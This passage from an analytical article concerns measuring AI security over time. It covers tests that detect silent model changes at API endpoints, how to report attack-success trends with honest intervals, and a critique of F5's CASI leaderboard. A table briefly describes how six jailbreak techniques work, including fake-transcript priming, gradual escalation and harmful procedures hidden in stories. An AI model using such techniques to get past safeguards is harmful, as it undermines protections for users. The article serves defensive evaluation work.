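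The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two didn't reply.

The 2026 method needs only the text of the answer. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to its weights can break the tie. The test sends five such prompts three times each and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. On a benchmark of small changes to open models, it scored 0.90 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model equality testing scored 0.88 and cost $67. Over 23 days, the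 new test found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints, including Together AI's redirected Mistral model.

A provider might also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

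Passing a model equality test doesn't prove that the model is the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used this kind of test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send those to the genuine model, a tactic that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls benchmark evasion.

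These tests can detect that a system has changed, but not whether its security got better or worse. They would flag a change if the provider strengthened its model's refusals or accidentally weakened them, and they might also flag new server hardware that has no effect on security. The size of a change is also a poor predictor of its effect. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on coding problems, the statistical distance between the endpoints' answers accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

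The tests are still useful alongside a security scan. An alarm is a good reason to run an extra scan that day, and the company can monitor a hosted judge the same way. An alarm also dates the change independently of the attack success rate, so the company can test for a step at that date without the penalty for searching all 12 possible dates. The 37 suspected changes occurred over 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring, or 0.86 a year per endpoint. At that rate, an endpoint has less than a 2% chance of a suspected change in a given week, so an alarm in the same week as a jump in the success rate is unlikely to be a coincidence.

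## Reporting a trend and judging a published one

Once the company has traced a change as far as it can, it has to explain the result to people who didn't run the scans. A customer or auditor who sees a line rise from 12% to 15% can't check the claim behind it without knowing how the company produced the line. Most of the necessary facts fit in a short table, like this one for the invented series up to the eighth Monday.

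| Item | Entry for the Monday scan |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Success rate per attempt on these 200 probes, for an attacker who uses the public chat window and hasn't seen the system prompt |
| Probes | Set version 1, unchanged since the A/A scans; 5 attempts per probe, each in a fresh session |
| Judge | Version 1; marks 80% of real successes and 5% of failed attacks, estimated from 200 hand-labelled answers |
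| Scans | 5 A/A scans, then 8 Monday scans |
| Latest result | 14.8%, with a 95% interval from 11.6% to 18.0% that includes run-level noise |
| Attempts | 1,000 planned, 1,000 scored; 9 timed out and the scanner resent them |
| Breaks in the series | None |
| Alarm rule | CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, chosen before the first Monday |

A reader can use these entries to catch several mistakes. For 1,000 independent attempts, the simple formula gives an interval of 12.6% to 17.0% around 14.8%. A report with an interval that narrow has probably left out run-level noise. Even the wider interval that includes this noise may be too narrow, because it is based on only five A/A scans.

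Knowing the number of planned attempts lets readers calculate how much the missing results could change the success rate. In the earlier example, errors left 120 successes out of 800 attempts, with 200 results missing. The rate over all 1,000 would be 12% if none of the missing attempts had succeeded and 32% if all of them had.

A company that keeps its probes private can still show that it hasn't edited them between scans by publishing a hash of the probe file with each scan. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's text, and in practice changing even one letter produces a different hash.

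When the company changes its probes or its judge, it should leave a gap in the chart's line and give the date and the reason. If it ran an overlap scan, it should plot both scores, one on each side of the gap. It should also give the date it set the alarm rule, because a company that picks its threshold after seeing the scores can choose whether there is an alarm. If it watches 25 categories and reports the one that jumped, it should mention the other 24.

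NIST's 2026 report on AI evaluation supports the first item in the table. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions, and a security report should likewise make clear whether its results apply only to these 200 probes or to attacks in general. A company that fits one of NIST's statistical models should also list the assumptions it made.

After the eighth Monday, the company could report that the success rate on its 200 probes averaged 14.1% over the last seven scans, against a baseline of 12.0%. It would add that this set off the alarm, and that it doesn't yet know whether the assistant or the judge changed. The evidence supports that report, but not a headline saying the assistant had become 18% less secure.

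### What F5's index measures

The same checks apply to a trend that someone else has published. F5, an American security company, publishes the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which scores popular language models each month from 0 to 100. A higher score means a more secure model.

F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) argues that an ordinary attack success rate is misleading because it treats all attacks as equal. It can hide the fact that one model may be breached by a simple request while another is breached only by a coordinated group of attacking agents. F5's *When high scores aren’t enough* (2025) explains that CASI also weighs the severity of a successful breach, the complexity of the attack, and the "defensive breaking point", which is the easiest route to a successful attack as measured by computing power.

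Those are sensible things to care about, but they make it hard to say what the score estimates. An attack success rate estimates a probability, whereas a CASI score of 80 isn't a percentage. A reader would need the weights to know what a fall to 70 means, and F5's introduction names the ingredients without giving their weights. To its credit, F5 Labs, the company's research arm, has put the data behind the leaderboard on GitHub for independent analysis, with a short outline of the method.

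### A test that changes every month

F5 built the index on an attack library from CalypsoAI, a company it had bought, and says the library gains more than 10,000 new attack prompts a month. F5 (2026) repeated the figure in a February press release, which also described the leaderboards as standardized and consistent. The figure refers to the library, and neither announcement gives how many new prompts enter a month's CASI test or how many old ones stay.

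New kinds of attack are easier to trace because F5 Labs announces them in a monthly article. It added one in November 2025 (F5 Labs, 2025) and another in February 2026 (F5 Labs, 2026). By July it had added four more, in *CASI Leaderboard Shifts, Sugar-Coated Poison, and the Expanding AI Attack Surface* (2026), *The Small Model Cliff* (2026), *Topic Bridge* (2026) and *Adversarial Tales* (2026).

| Month | New attack | How it works |
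|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Fallacy Failure | Asks for a deliberately wrong explanation of something forbidden; the model often gives the right one |
| February 2026 | Invasive Context Engineering | Supplies a fake transcript in which the model has already agreed |
| March 2026 | Sugar-Coated Poison | Starts with harmless professional questions and slowly turns to the harmful one |
| May 2026 | BiasJailbreak | Repeats a harmful request with different demographic groups in it |
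| June 2026 | Topic Bridge | Invents a conversation that drifts from the user's topic to the attacker's instruction |
| July 2026 | Adversarial Tales | Hides a harmful procedure in a cyberpunk story and asks for a literary analysis |

F5 has a good case for renewing the test. *Sugar-Coated Poison* reported an 87% success rate on older models, and F5 Labs found that the attack works less well on newer ones. A suite frozen in 2025 would therefore make many models look safer than they are. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) adds that libraries of known jailbreaks work poorly when attackers can keep the same intent and change how they present it.

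A renewed test suits a buyer who wants to know which model best resists current attacks. Scores from one month's run are comparable as long as all the models face the same attacks. In May, for example, F5 Labs tested eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model. The version with 2 billion parameters scored 1.28 and the one with 4 billion scored 80.00, a gap too large for noise to plausibly explain.

Comparing one month with another is harder, because new attacks can change an average even when the models stay the same. F5 partly acknowledges this. F5 Labs wrote in March that providers' scores fluctuate as new attack techniques emerge, and F5 calls its scores comparative measures, not permanent certifications. It tells readers to consider the exact model version and assessment date.

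### The chart and the decimals

Each monthly article has a chart of the last six months, which shows only the ten highest-scoring models in any given month. F5 warns that models may appear and disappear for that reason. A model whose security collapses will usually drop off the chart, so the chart omits the changes that a customer would most want to see. (F5 Labs does discuss some of those falls in its text, and in May it drew a separate chart of them.)

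The score needed to reach the top ten also changes. In March, it was more than 86 points, according to F5 Labs. In July, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra placed fourth with 83.68. F5 may have stopped testing some of the older leaders, or the test may have become harder.

The monthly articles from March to July 2026 give scores to two decimal places without a margin of error, and they don't mention a fixed core of attacks. The outline on GitHub lists five metrics, none of which is an interval. F5 may still have a margin of error or a fixed core, and the data files are the place to check.

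When published scores come without an interval, a reader can roughly estimate the noise from a model that seems stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.06, 96.45, 98.43 and 98.15 from February to May. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so two of them would typically differ by about 1.3. In late 2026, the top five models on F5 Labs' front page ranged from 94.90 for Claude Haiku 5.5 down to 93.34 for Claude Fable 5.2, so their order could easily be due to chance. However, some of Sonnet's variation may have come from new attacks that lowered every model's score together, in which case the ranking is more reliable than this estimate suggests.

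### The small falls of June and July

In July, F5 Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had dropped from 91.62 to 89.67 since June and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 93.63 to 92.54, but gave no cause. Both drops are within ordinary noise by the estimate above. Sonnet 4.5 moved by 1.98 points between March and April, slightly more than Opus did.

Adversarial Tales, which joined the suite that month, could also account for both falls. If CASI were simply 100 minus the average attack success rate, Haiku's June score would mean a success rate of 6.4%. In the original research, Adversarial Tales succeeded in 35% of attempts against Haiku 4.5, so giving it just under 4% of the suite's weight would lower Haiku's score by 1.1 points. A weight of 5% would produce Opus's whole fall if the attack succeeded against it at the 47.5% average for Anthropic's models.

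The new attack can't fully explain July's results. Grok 4.3, from xAI, fell from 26.99 to 16.25, but under the same simple formula, a new attack with a 5% weight could have lowered its score by at most 1.3 points. Opus 4.8's capability score also fell, from 61.4% to 55.7%. F5 bases that score on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, which a new jailbreak shouldn't affect. Either Opus was running differently in July or F5 had changed its capability tests. A change in the tests seems more likely, because Google's two strongest models scored 57.2% and 55.3% in June, while July's latest flagships scored between roughly 38% and 53%.

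June looks even more like a change in the test. In the text description of its June chart, F5 Labs notes a decline for all the models, and Topic Bridge joined the suite that month. A harder test is a simpler explanation than ten leading models all becoming weaker in the same month.

### A fall of 29 points

In August, F5 reported that one model had lost more than 29 points in a month and that another had moved by more than 55 points over the period it examined. It also said that providers can update system prompts, classifiers and safety controls without changing the model's name.

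The August article doesn't name the two models, but its figures match those F5 Labs published in May. MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 86.44 in April to 57.09 in May, and Gemini 3 Pro preview moved 55.7 points between February and May. The May article linked silent updates to Gemini and to OpenAI's original GPT-5. It discussed MiniMax-M2.5 separately, as a newcomer that had scored well once, and gave no cause for its fall. The August article describes the fall right before the passage on silent updates, so most readers will connect the two.

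They may be right. Chance is unlikely to explain a 29-point change, because the score of MiniMax's earlier M2 model varied by no more than 6.5 points over four months. Several Claude models and GPT-5.2 barely moved over the same period, which is evidence against a fault that affected every score alike. Silent changes also have a precedent, as F5 Labs' *CASI Leaderboard Shifts, Developer Role Attack, and Three Concerning Incidents* (2026) notes that xAI had previously modified its system prompts without notice. When Grok 4.20 scored 89.61 in April, F5 Labs concluded that it couldn't tell whether the score reflected the model itself or settings that xAI could reverse. That conclusion was right, and the same uncertainty applies to MiniMax-M2.5.

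The main rival explanation is BiasJailbreak, which joined the suite in the month of the fall. If CASI were a simple average, this attack would need about a third of the total weight to lower MiniMax-M2.5's score by 29 points, even if it always worked. But CASI also depends on the breaking point, which is the minimum resources a successful attack needs. If F5 keeps the old attacks, adding new ones can lower this minimum but can't raise it. A single new attack that needs few resources and works against one model could therefore cut that model's score sharply without changing the scores of models that resist it. The steady Claude scores are useful as rough reference targets, but they can't rule out this explanation.

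F5 may also have reached the model through a different host or with different settings in May, or its judge may have handled the model's answers differently. The first check is to compare the April and May results on the attacks used in both tests. If MiniMax-M2.5 did much worse on those, BiasJailbreak isn't the explanation. Reading the answers would then check whether the judge scored them correctly. A notice from the provider or an independent test of the API showing that the model changed between the two runs would be evidence of a silent update.

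F5's reported improvements need the same care. In April, F5 Labs reported that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had risen about 30 points since February, from the low-to-mid 50s to the mid-to-high 80s. It put this under the heading of sustained improvement and thought updated safety classifiers were the likely cause. But F5 Labs had given the same two models 80.31 and 84.53 in November, so most of the rise was a recovery from a fall of similar size, which the April article doesn't mention. Perhaps the attack added in February exposed a weakness that OpenAI then fixed, but a fault in the February run would produce the same pattern of scores.

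### One small model with two scores

*The authority trap* gives two CASI scores for Qwen3.5-4B. It cites a score of 80 to show how much safer the model is than the 2-billion-parameter version. In the next paragraph, it cites a score of 58 to show that a model can do badly on CASI but well on F5's other index, the Agentic Resistance Score, which measures resistance to long attacks by AI agents. Qwen3.5-4B scored 91.04 on that index.

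The 80 comes from the May test. F5 gives no date for the 58, but it follows several scores from July, so the model probably lost 22 points in about two months. F5 itself advises reading a score together with its assessment date, but the article omits the date for both scores.

A silent update is a less likely explanation here, because anyone can download Qwen3.5-4B and keep the same copy. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* lists its weights as publicly available under the Apache 2.0 licence. S5 Labs' *Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B* (2026), from a company unrelated to F5 Labs, reported in early March that the weights of the small Qwen3.5 models were already out, more than two months before F5 published the first score. If F5 ran its own copy, the weights stayed the same, so the change must have come from the attacks, the judge or the way F5 ran the model. If F5 used a hosted copy, the hosting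 company could have changed something. Neither article says whether F5 ran its own copy or used a hosted one.

The attacks are an obvious possible cause. Topic Bridge and Adversarial Tales both arrived between May and the end of July, and Adversarial Tales succeeded 91% of the time against Qwen models in the original research. But by simple averaging, Adversarial Tales would need almost a third of the weight to account for the 22-point change on its own.

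The reasoning setting is another possible cause. Dataconomy's entry covers Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning off, which suggests that users can also turn it on. F5 Labs found gaps of up to 30 points between reasoning and non-reasoning versions within a model family. In June, it gave Grok 4.20 a score of 51.95 without reasoning and 9.18 with it. If F5 Labs tested Qwen3.5-4B in one mode in May and in the other mode later, that could account for the whole difference.

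F5 could settle the question with little effort by downloading the weights, fixing the reasoning setting and the judge, and running the model on its own machine, first with the May attacks and then with the later ones. Scores near 80 and 58 would show that the new attacks caused the fall. If both runs gave about 58, the May score must have come from a different setup.
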